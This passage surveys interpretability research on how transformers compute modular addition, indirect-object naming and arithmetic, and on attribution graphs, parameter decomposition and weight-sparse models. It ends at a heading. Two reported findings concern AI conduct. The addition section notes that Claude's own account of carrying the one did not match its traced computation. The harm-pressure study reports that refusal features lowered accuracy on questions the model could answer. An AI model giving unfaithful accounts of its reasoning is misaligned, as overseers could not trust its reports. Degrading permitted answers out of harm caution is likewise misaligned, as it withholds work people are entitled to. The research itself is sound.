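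The network instead represents each number as an angle and adds the angles. On an ordinary clock, 10 o'clock is at 300 degrees and three hours is 90 degrees, so the sum is 390 degrees, which is the same as 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock. The network stores only the sine and cosine of each angle, so it adds the angles with two identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y$$
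$$\sin(x+y) = \sin x\cos y + \cos x\sin y$$

For angles of 300 and 90 degrees, the angle-addition formulas give a cosine of 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87 and a sine of −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. These are the cosine and sine of 30 degrees, because the angles add to 390 degrees, which is 30 degrees past a full turn.

The network does this on five circles at once. On circle $k$, each step from one number to the next turns by $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, and training settled on $k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The embedding matrix supplies the sines and cosines, and the attention and MLP layers compute the products. The output matrices then give each candidate answer $c$ the score

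$$\text{logit}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the weight of each circle. Every cosine equals 1 when $c$ is the right answer. The table shows the scores for 60 + 70, which is 130, or 17 modulo 113, with every weight set to 1.

| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
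| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

17 and 25 are at almost the same point on the first circle, because eight steps of $w_{14}$ make almost exactly one full turn, but the other circles separate them.

The evidence for this account is unusually good. The formula explains 95% of the variance in the logits, and replacing the network's logits with the formula's output lowered the loss on unseen sums. Removing the five frequencies left the network performing no better than chance, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance.

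Nanda and colleagues also used the account to explain grokking. Their network trained on 30% of the possible sums and memorized them quickly, but needed about 10,000 passes through the data to get the rest right. By tracking the five frequencies, they found that the circular method grew steadily while performance on unseen sums was still poor. The sudden improvement came when weight decay removed the memorized answers. This is direct evidence for the "cleanup" period that Kumar and colleagues mention, though only in a tiny network trained on one task.

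### The Clock and the Pizza

Similar networks can learn a different method. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59. Some had ordinary attention, and others had attention weights that didn't depend on the input. Both kinds placed the numbers on circles, but only those with ordinary attention used the method above, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock.

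The Clock has to multiply values that come from different inputs. Attention makes this easy, because a head multiplies attention weights computed from some tokens by information from others. The networks with constant attention used a method called the Pizza, which averages the two points instead:

$$\frac{E_a+E_b}{2} = \cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

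For a given $a+b$, the midpoint always lies on the same line through the center of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 10 and 3 is at 15 degrees, half the angle of the correct answer, 1 o'clock. The midpoint of 4 and 9, which also add up to 1 o'clock, is on the same line but on the other side of the center. The network has to identify the line regardless of which side the midpoint is on. This takes an absolute value, which ReLU neurons can compute easily.

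The Pizza fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. The midpoints of 10 and 4 and of 9 and 3 are both at the center, although the first pair adds up to 2 o'clock and the second to 12. The Pizza's scores are the Clock's multiplied by $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|$, so they shrink as the numbers get closer to being opposite. Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the methods apart. On single circles in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the logits and the Clock formula about 75%. The network compensated by using several circles, since numbers opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. One circle alone gave 33% accuracy, and three gave 91%.

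Two networks with nearly the same design can learn the same table of sums in different ways. Zhong and colleagues found that the learned method switched sharply as they varied the network's width and the strength of its attention, and that some networks learned still more complex solutions. Gavin McCracken and colleagues argued in 2025 that the differences are less fundamental than they look, and that all these networks share a single algorithm at a more abstract level, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. Both views could be right, but the more abstract description leaves out where a Pizza network is weakest.

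An unfamiliar algorithm can be short and still hard to discover. Once Nanda and colleagues had found the circles, they could describe the whole computation in a few equations. A researcher who considered only ordinary addition with a correction at the end would not have found the algorithm.

### Finding the indirect object

In 2022, Wang, Variengien and colleagues attempted something similar in *Interpretability in the Wild* with a real language model, GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads. They gave it unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the next word should be "Mary". GPT-2 small assigned the right name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time.

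A programmer could list the names, discard the one that appears twice and return the remaining one. Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads in GPT-2, in seven classes, that do roughly this. They worked backward from the output, replacing the signal one head sends to another with the signal it sends when the model reads a sentence containing three unrelated names, and checked whether the model's preference for "Mary" fell.

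| Class of head | What it does in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | Record "John" at the token after it, "went" |
| Induction heads | Attend from the second "John" to "went", showing that "John" has appeared before |
| Duplicate-token heads | Attend from the second "John" directly to the first |
| S-inhibition heads | Carry this information to the last word, "to", and reduce attention to "John" |
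| Name mover heads | Attend from "to" to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | Copy "Mary" if the name movers are missing |

GPT-2 uses two routes to detect the repeated name. The S-inhibition heads then direct attention away from "John" rather than deleting it, mostly by passing on the position of the first "John" and, to a lesser extent, the name itself. The negative heads make the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues suspect that this limits the loss when the model would otherwise be confidently wrong.

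The account led to a successful prediction. If GPT-2 relies on repetition, repeating "Mary" should make it choose the wrong name more often. Inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23%. Repeating "John" again had no such effect. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

The circuit by itself kept 87% of the model's preference for the right name. But an automated search found groups of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, so the 26 heads can't be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues also didn't explain the MLP layers, which GPT-2 needs to do the task.

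### How self-repair misleads ablation

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, GPT-2's preference for the right name fell by only 5%. Other heads, called backup name movers, took over the copying, and the researchers listed the eight strongest. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on their own prompts in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, and the preference fell from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing the backups as well lowered the preference by 1.9 times the sum of the individual effects.

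Ablation can underestimate the backups as well as the name movers, because a backup adds little while the name movers are working. Gong and colleagues proved that measurements of single heads in the intact model can't always distinguish a completely inactive backup from an irrelevant head. They remove each head twice, once with the name movers present and once without, and look for heads whose effect grows when the name movers are gone. This ranks a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model.

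This redundancy makes researchers' experiments less reliable for finding the algorithm. The algorithm is still no harder to describe, since the backups also copy the name that isn't repeated.

Wang and colleagues guessed that backups come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found compensation between layers in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, which counts against this guess. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) then found self-repair on ordinary text in several families of models, though it was partial and varied a lot from token to token. Sometimes removing a head improved the prediction.

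Some self-repair doesn't involve any other head or neuron. Rushing and Nanda traced perhaps 30% of it to the normalization before the final step. If $S$ is the size of the residual stream before the ablation, $S'$ is the size afterward and $d$ is the head's direct contribution to the correct logit, which the ablation removes, then the logit changes by

$$\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} - \frac{S}{S'}\,d$$

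Removing a head whose output points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions grow. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributed 0.5, and the divisor falls from $S$ to $S'$, with $S/S' = 1.02$. Removing the head then changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, which is less than half of what the head contributed.

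Another part of the self-repair comes from GPT-2's two negative heads, which account for 39% of it in this task. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) showed that these heads lower the logit of a token that earlier parts of the model already predict. When the name movers are removed, the negative heads have less to suppress.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that most self-repair comes from units that follow the same rule before and after an ablation. Suppose a name mover raises the logit of "Mary" by 3 and a second unit responds by lowering it by 1. Removing the name mover also removes this response, so the logit falls by 2 instead of 3, which looks as if something repaired a loss of 1.

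To test this, they varied the strength of a signal gradually instead of deleting it. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, found the one or two neurons that carried about half of the answer, and set those neurons' signal to a level $\lambda$, where 1 is normal, 0 is no signal and −1 is the signal for the opposite answer. A later unit's contribution to the right answer mostly followed a straight line:

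$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope $\gamma$ reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. In GPT-2's name task, seven of the ten testable heads fit the rule, all with negative slopes.

This can be reconciled with Gong and colleagues' description of backups as dormant. With own = 1 and $\gamma$ = −1, a unit contributes nothing in the intact model and 1 when the signal is gone, so an ordinary ablation would make it look like a backup that had switched on. With the signal at half strength, the line predicts a contribution of 0.5, while a real switch might still be at zero. Ahmad and colleagues' lines predicted the half-strength results fairly well ($R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91), which favors gradual responses, but their main evidence comes from a single task.

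### Several circuits for one task

Later work also raised doubts about whether the name task has a single circuit. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to find small sets of connections in GPT-2 that can do the task alone, and penalized the search for reusing connections it had already found. Two of the resulting subnetworks, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, chose the right name every time but shared only 96 connections. Chen and colleagues conclude that researchers who find a circuit have found one valid way to do the task and shouldn't call it *the* mechanism.

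The search finds connections that can do the task, but the full model may rely on others. When Chen and colleagues removed the first subnetwork, over 90% of the second stayed in place, but accuracy fell to 46%, about the same as guessing. So the second subnetwork can do the task alone, but what remains of it doesn't do the task alongside the rest of GPT-2. The loss of the 96 connections that the two subnetworks share might explain this, or other parts of the model might interfere.

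*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that GPT-2 handles different sentences differently. It traces a separate circuit for each sentence instead of averaging over many. GPT-2's circuits fell into two clear groups, depending on which name came first. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and a name mover relies on that mark. When the answer is the first of the two names, the same name mover relies on more general signs of a repeated structure. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the circuits depended more on the exact wording.

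A language model named these signals, so the names are less certain than the grouping. Its descriptions passed a basic statistical check for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 and 31% in the larger Gemma-2 2B. Still, the grouping suggests that Wang and colleagues' three steps are an average over at least two methods.

### Arithmetic as a collection of partial rules

Modular addition is an artificial task, but language models also learn ordinary arithmetic from text. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied how four models, mainly Llama3-8B, solve problems such as "226 − 68 =". A few attention heads bring the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLP neurons in the second half of the model produce the answer. About 200 neurons per layer were enough to account for most of the model's performance on each operation.

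Each of these neurons follows a simple rule. One responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 by raising the logits of the numbers in that range. Others respond to conditions such as the first number being even. Several rules together can give an answer that no single rule gives. Suppose one neuron raises the logits of numbers from 150 to 180, another those of numbers ending in 8, and a third those of numbers from 140 to 160. The first two make 158, 168 and 178 the strongest candidates, and the third puts 158 ahead.

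Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They assigned 91% of the important neurons to rule types such as ranges and remainders. When they removed all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the problems that the rule covers fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%, and it fell less on other problems. The model still solved many of the covered problems because other rules also supported the right answer. When the intact model made mistakes, the matching neurons raised the correct answer's logit less than they did on problems it got right, even though slightly more neurons matched.

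A programmer would subtract column by column and borrow when necessary, which takes a few lines of code and works for numbers of any length. But Llama3-8B reads each number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it doesn't receive the digits separately. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models reading one digit at a time might learn something closer to column subtraction.

Studies from 2025 found more order in how language models do arithmetic. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) reported that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points along a helix and add them with a version of the Clock. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found separate groups of neurons for each digit position across a range of models. In the study that found Claude 3.5 Haiku planning its rhyme, Jack Lindsey and colleagues (2025) also used attribution graphs, which map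 how features influence each other on one prompt, to follow the model as it added 36 and 59. One path computed an approximate sum, around 92, another computed the last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described carrying the one, which didn't match the paths they had traced.

These findings conflict less than the titles suggest. A neuron that responds to results ending in 5 is active at every tenth number, so it could be both one of the heuristics and part of a circular representation. Nikankin and colleagues accept that such repeating patterns are involved but consider them only part of the mechanism. The important disagreement is about how far the method extends. A true helix would work the same way for all numbers in its range, while separate rules could leave gaps, so comparing mistakes across many pairs of numbers would be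 a good test.

If the heuristics account is mostly right, arithmetic is hard to explain for the opposite reason from modular addition. A rule such as "the result is between 150 and 180" is easy to understand, but a full explanation of one operation in Llama3-8B would list about 3,200 neurons and the strength of each. There may be no shorter explanation that also predicts the model's mistakes.

### Parts shared between tasks

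These circuits also overlap. In Llama3-8B, about 45% of the important neurons for each arithmetic operation matter only for that operation, and the rest also matter for at least one other. Induction heads help predict the next token in "The Dursleys" by copying it, but they have a different role in GPT-2's name task. There, their output shows where the repeated name first appeared, and the S-inhibition heads use that information to direct attention elsewhere.

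A label based on one task can therefore be wrong for another. A researcher who knew these heads only from the name task might call them repetition detectors and be surprised when removing them made GPT-2 worse at continuing a list. A part can also do the same thing in two tasks but with different information. Franco and colleagues ran the name task in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese on mGPT, a multilingual model. It used many of the same components in all four languages, but the signals passing between them were partly specific to each language, which a list of the heads involved would not have shown. The circuits for Spanish and Portuguese were more alike than those for less closely related languages, though four languages are too few to establish a pattern.

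## The idea of a sparse wiring diagram inside a dense network

Researchers recovered the algorithms in the previous section one task at a time. A more ambitious hope is that a whole model has a single diagram, with a unit for each concept and a line for each real connection, and that the diagram has few enough lines for people to follow. The argument for it has four steps:

1. Any one prediction uses only a few of the concepts that the model has learned.
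2. Each concept depends directly on only a few others.
3. The model has too little room to give every concept its own unit, so its dense weights approximate a larger network that does, and in which most connections are missing.
4. So anyone who found the right units could draw the computation with few lines.

The second step seems natural, since a concept such as "suspension bridge" shouldn't need input from French verb endings. The third step comes from work on superposition, and Elhage and colleagues described their toy networks in similar terms. Cammarata rejects the third step because he thinks a network's own neurons are already the right units.

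### Few units, few connections or few causes

"Sparse" can mean that few units are active at once, that few connections exist, or that few causes account for a prediction. A network can have one of these properties without the others. In the imaginary networks below, 1,000 features feed 1,000 features in the next layer.

| Type of network | Active features per layer | Inputs per feature | Connections in the full diagram | Connections in use on one prediction |
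|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few active features | 20 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 400 |
| Few connections | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Both | 20 | 10 | 10,000 | 200 at most |

If all features are connected but only a few are active at a time, researchers can draw a small diagram for each prediction, yet they still need a million lines to describe the whole network. Connections in use can also differ in importance. If five of the 400 supply 90% of a prediction, a drawing with five lines explains it fairly well, but if all 400 contribute equally, no small drawing will.

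The best-supported part of this idea is that only a few features are active at a time. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a dictionary of 30 million features on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and on average only 235 were active per token. The number is low partly because training penalized active features, and the dictionary's reconstructions had an error of 21.7%. A low number of active features also doesn't show that each feature has few connections.

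### How overlap creates false connections

Suppose a feature $s$ writes to the residual stream along a direction $d_s$, and a later feature $t$ reads from it along a direction $e_t$. The strength of the direct connection between them, often called a virtual weight because the model doesn't store it anywhere, is

$$V_{st} = e_t \cdot d_s$$

This is zero only if the two directions are exactly perpendicular. Random directions in 1,024 dimensions typically overlap by $1/\sqrt{1024}$, or about 0.03, so "French verb ending" would have a connection of about that size to "suspension bridge" even if that connection served no purpose. In a model with a million features, each feature would have about a million false connections. Some 1,400 of them would be stronger than 0.1, so a real connection of strength 0.1 would be hard to find among them.

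The overlaps also add up. If fifty unrelated features are active with a value of 1, their effects on another feature's reading are some positive and some negative, so they partly cancel, leaving a typical total of $\sqrt{50} \times 0.031$, or about 0.22. With a threshold of 0.5, this noise would wrongly activate about 12,000 of a million features. A threshold of 1 would reduce the false activations to about three, but it would miss about half of the features that are present. These figures are rough, since training can arrange directions better than chance.

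Olah and colleagues call the useless connections interference weights. The pentagon network from the toy model only has to copy five features, so its ideal diagram has five lines, one from each feature to its own output. But the actual weights between features, $W^\top W$, also include 20 interference weights, ten of 0.31 and ten of −0.81.

Olah and colleagues trained a larger toy network, with 100 features in 20 dimensions, twice, from different random starts. The real connections were clearly positive in both copies, while each interference weight in one copy was unrelated to the same weight in the other. But size alone doesn't separate the two kinds, because in a more realistic toy network some interference weights were as large as real ones.

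Olah and colleagues suggest two better definitions. An interference weight could be the difference between an actual weight and the weight an uncompressed network would learn, or a connection whose removal doesn't raise the loss. Both are impractical to compute for every connection in a large model, since 30 million features have hundreds of trillions of possible pairs. Olah and colleagues think people checking a model for dangerous behavior can probably ignore interference weights, but they aren't fully convinced. The weights do affect the output, and one hypothesis is that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that fool a network.

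### A tiny language model that stays dense

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for these weights in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They multiplied out its matrices to get about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" raises the logit of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this connection affects a prediction, it increases the loss.

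Many connections turned out to be unnecessary. Removing the 70% with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. But the remaining 15% is still about 50 million connections, or about 17 times the model's number of parameters. When Turner and colleagues kept only 1%, the predictions became much worse. In a random sample, almost half of the connections lowered the loss at least slightly on average.

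Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the connections provide 90% of the total benefit, if the benefits of separate connections add up. Even that 2.4% would be more than twice as many connections as the original model has parameters.

This counts against the idea that each concept depends on few others, at least for these units. Turner and colleagues suspect that the units are the problem. A diagram that links parts of speech, for example, could need far fewer lines than one that links 4,096 individual tokens. Their explanation is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because researchers can blame any failure on their choice of units. The model was also very small and still improving when training ended, so larger models might give different results.

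### Drawing a diagram for one prompt

Researchers can avoid most interference weights by explaining one prompt at a time, because a feature that is inactive on a prompt has no effect there, however strong those weights are. Olah and colleagues say this was their main reason for developing attribution graphs, which Ameisen and colleagues build in several steps.

They begin by training a transcoder to imitate the model's MLP layers with features that are rarely active. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder replaces the MLP's nonlinear computation, which makes the connections between features much simpler. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

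$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ holds the feature activations, and $\hat y^\ell$ is the approximation of the MLP's output. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero.

In an 18-layer test model, replacing all the MLP layers with the largest transcoder preserved the most likely next token in only about half of cases. The test covered just the tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add error terms that exactly make up the difference between the transcoder's output and that of the original MLP layers. They also hold the attention weights and normalization scales at their values in the original model.

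With those parts fixed, each feature's input is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and errors:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of feature $s$, $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of all the direct paths from $s$ to $t$, and $h_t$ is the total that determines whether $t$ is active. Take the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and a connection of 0.6 to "say Austin", it contributes 1.2. If "say a capital" contributes 0.9 and an error term −0.2, the total is 1.9.

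The full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, so software removes the parts with little influence on the answer. Researchers then group similar features by hand and test the result by changing those features in the original model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) suppressed the Texas features and activated ones for California, which led Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer "Sacramento".

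### The graph for 36 + 59

The two paths that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59 each have several steps in the graph.

| Path | Features for the inputs | Intermediate feature | Feature for the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate size | One number is near 36, the other near 60 | "Near 36 plus near 60" | Near 92 |
| Last digit | One number ends in 6, the other in 9 | "Ends in 6 plus ends in 9" | Ends in 5 |

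Features for the sum then combine to favor 95. Ameisen and colleagues call the intermediate features lookup tables because they work like entries in a memorized addition table.

The model needs an intermediate step because of how a single feature computes. Suppose a feature adds one value $f(a)$ for the first number and another value $g(b)$ for the second, and is active when the total passes a threshold. A feature for "the sum is 5" should be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, but not for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. However,

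$$[f(1)+g(4)] + [f(2)+g(3)] = [f(1)+g(3)] + [f(2)+g(4)]$$

If both totals on the left pass the threshold, at least one on the right must too. So no feature of this kind can detect a sum in one step, but a later feature can detect one by combining several lookup tables.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by setting groups of features to the negative of their normal values. Suppressing "ends in 6" disrupted the last-digit path and left the approximate one mostly intact, as the graph predicted. The model then answered 98, as if both numbers ended in 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The graph therefore separates the two paths correctly but doesn't predict exactly what happens when one is disrupted.

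The lookup tables also work outside arithmetic problems. The feature for 6 + 9 was active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the model predicted the year, 1995. The volume number and the journal's founding date determine the year, so predicting it requires addition. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the model reuses the same connections in very different texts, as it would have to if a single diagram described the whole model.

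For addition, Ameisen and colleagues drew something close to a general diagram. They considered only features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 problems that add two numbers from 0 to 99, and most of the connections between those features made sense without reference to any particular problem. Without a restriction like this, they found connections between features rather difficult to understand, partly because of interference.

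### What the graphs leave out

The biggest omission from attribution graphs is how attention patterns form. In "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", an induction head attends to "Sally" because it follows an earlier "Aunt". The graph shows only that "Sally" in the text leads to "Sally" in the answer, because the method takes the attention weights as given. When asked in which year World War II ended, the model chose option B, 1945, and the graph traced that choice to a feature for text that follows "(b)". It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues found three features that seem to mark the correct answer only by investigating further by hand.

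Anthropic published a method in July 2025 that explains attention patterns through interactions between features. *Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings* (Goel, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to 129 questions that Claude 3.5 Haiku normally answered perfectly. When the prompt mentioned a harmful purpose, accuracy fell to 48%. Features that detect harm interacted with a refusal feature to reduce attention to the correct answer. Suppressing the refusal feature alone raised accuracy to 93%, so a few causes can sometimes explain attention too.

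Features that are off can also matter. Claude has "can't answer" features that are on by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why Claude answers a question about Michael Jordan, researchers need to know why the "can't answer" features are off, but the standard graph includes only active features. They found this circuit by comparing the prompt with one about an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin.

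Error terms have no explanation. When a request for password-stealing software was written in scrambled letters, almost everything in the graph at those letters was an error term, so the researchers couldn't trace what had made the model refuse. Safety researchers particularly need explanations of how the model handles strange inputs like this one, but a transcoder is likely to imitate the model poorly on them.

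A graph can also be simpler than the model. On a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, separate transcoders for each layer showed features for the city and the country reinforcing one another over several layers, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to a single step. Its graphs are easier to read, with an average path length of 2.3 compared with 3.7, but they may leave out steps the model takes. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the original model and in their replacement for it, the effects were similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8) but diverged considerably in later layers.

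A graph explains less as researchers prune more of it. Ameisen and colleagues measure this with a completeness score, the share of the influence on the answer that comes from features in the graph rather than from errors or deleted parts. For one prompt about an acronym, the score fell from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27.

Even the features that remain can have misleading labels. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, found two features that both seemed to represent "green" when the model answered a question about the color of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature connected mostly to features for numerical color codes, and suppressing it did change the answer to a question about the code for green.

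Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The published examples come from that quarter, so they show that some predictions have a readable explanation, but not that most do. According to Neuronpedia, researchers from several organizations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have since replicated and extended the method.

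### Splitting up the weights

Parameter decomposition avoids the need for a second network that imitates the first. It splits a model's own weights into simple parts that add up to the original:

$$\theta = \sum_c P_c$$

Many splits satisfy this equation, and most are useless. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced the approach in January 2025 and looked for the split that gives the shortest description of the parts used on each input. This criterion favors splits in which few parts are active at once and each active part involves few layers and simple matrices.

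The pentagon shows what such a split could look like. Its weight matrix $W$ has five columns, one for each feature's direction. Part 1 keeps the first column and sets the others to zero, part 2 keeps the second, and so on. The five directions overlap, but when only feature 1 is active, deleting parts 2 through 5 doesn't change the output.

In that first version, every part was as large as the whole network, so the method required too much computation for big models. Later in 2025, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues introduced Stochastic Parameter Decomposition, which requires less. As *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains, this method uses rank-one parts, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction in a single weight matrix. It also trains a small network to predict which parts each input needs, instead of choosing a fixed number.

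*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) extended this to VPD, the Goodfire method that Linsefors cites. VPD counts a part as unnecessary only if researchers can remove it, in any combination with the other unnecessary parts, without changing the output. Suppose one part raises a logit by 3 and another lowers it by 3. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so VPD should count both as necessary. During training, an adversarial search looks for the combination of removals that does the most damage.

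Methods of this kind have recovered known mechanisms in toy models, including mechanisms that use features in superposition. In a small transformer trained on an induction task, they recovered the induction heads. Braun and colleagues then decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, about half the size of GPT-2 small. They found roughly 10,000 parts in use, with an average of 205 needed per token. Many had clear roles, such as one in an attention layer that responded to the word "it". Most of the parts they examined in that layer's query and key matrices were spread over several heads. The method didn't use more parts when it was allowed more, so it seems to avoid the feature splitting that affects sparse autoencoders and transcoders.

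Keeping only the parts that VPD marked as having any importance raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after 12% of its training. This increase lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about a fifth. A longer adversarial search also wrecked the model's predictions by removing supposedly unnecessary parts. Braun and colleagues argue that a decomposition shouldn't have to survive every possible attack, but the search's success still leaves doubt about which parts the model needs. VPD needed fewer parts than transcoders for the same accuracy when each method used its standard training, but this advantage disappeared when they trained toward the same objective.

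The parts that parameter decomposition provides can still be densely connected. Turner and colleagues point out that these parts also communicate through the residual stream, so they should produce interference weights too. Olah and colleagues raise the separate concern that a sum of parts may not always match how a model shares its weights. For example, if two features point in opposite directions along one dimension and the model has to double both, a single weight of 2 is enough, and splitting it into one part per feature would be artificial.

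### Tasks that may have no short description

The strongest objection to the sparse-diagram idea is that a capable model may do some tasks in ways that have no short description, whatever units the diagram uses. For example, judging whether an essay is well written might depend on a thousand weak cues. If each cue adds 0.01 to a logit, together they add 10, but a diagram showing only a hundred of them accounts for just 1. A complete diagram would need a thousand lines, even if every cue had a clear meaning.

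Lindsey and colleagues come close to this conclusion. They report that even simple responses apparently require "an overwhelmingly large causal graph" to describe faithfully. In one case, a patient had swollen ankles and shortness of breath, and the model suggested asking about chest pain. The graph contained features for two heart conditions, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the model was weighing one against the other. Nikankin and colleagues' account of arithmetic, which involves about 3,200 neurons per operation, also suggests that some skills consist of many small rules.

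This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a poor choice of units can make a simple computation look complicated. The network that learned modular addition has a short description in terms of circles, but a list of its responses to individual numbers would need thousands of entries. No general method can prove that a computation has no shorter description, so researchers can find more support for the objection but are unlikely ever to settle it completely.

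Researchers could measure how many connections they need to reproduce a model's behavior on one task to a fixed accuracy, and repeat the measurement as methods improve. If the number keeps falling, the earlier units were probably wrong. If very different methods all level off at a similar high number, the objection would be much more convincing. Comparing models of different sizes on the same task would show whether better performance requires a longer description.

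Researchers could also test their methods on networks where the right answer is known. They could compress a sparse circuit into a dense network and check whether a method recovers it, then apply the same method to a network that has memorized random answers, where no short description should exist. A method that produces an equally neat diagram for both would be unreliable. For real models, a good diagram should predict the effect of a change before anyone tries it. For example, it should have predicted that Claude would answer 91 when researchers suppressed "ends in 9".

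Another approach is to train a model with few connections from the start. If it performs a task well, its wiring gives a short description of one way to do the task, though a dense model may do it another way.

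## Training a transformer with most of its connections removed

If dense weights are hard to follow because features overlap, a network with very few connections should have to keep its features apart. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by training small language models in which almost every weight is zero. The models still learned from the ordinary next-token loss, so the experiment also tests whether that loss necessarily produces tangled circuits.

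### Keeping one weight in a thousand

Gao and colleagues' transformers resemble GPT-2, and most have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers. After each training step, the software keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. The model starts out dense, and the share of weights it keeps shrinks over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. The gradient still covers every weight, so a removed connection can return if a later step makes its weight large enough.

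In a dense model of this width, each neuron takes input from all 2,048 numbers, or channels, in the stream. OpenAI says that a neuron in the sparse models has only a few dozen connections. This gives each channel a role of its own. Rotating the stream is harmless in a dense model, but it would make most of a sparse model's zero weights nonzero. It therefore makes sense to label a sparse model's channels one at a time.

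The models differ from ordinary ones in a few other ways. In most places inside a layer, only a quarter of the activations can be nonzero. A separate dense table adjusts the logits based only on the current token, so the sparse weights don't have to store which token tends to follow which. The vocabulary has only 2,048 tokens, and the training text is Python code written by OpenAI's own models, some of it deliberately simple and repetitive.

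### Pruning a model down to a circuit

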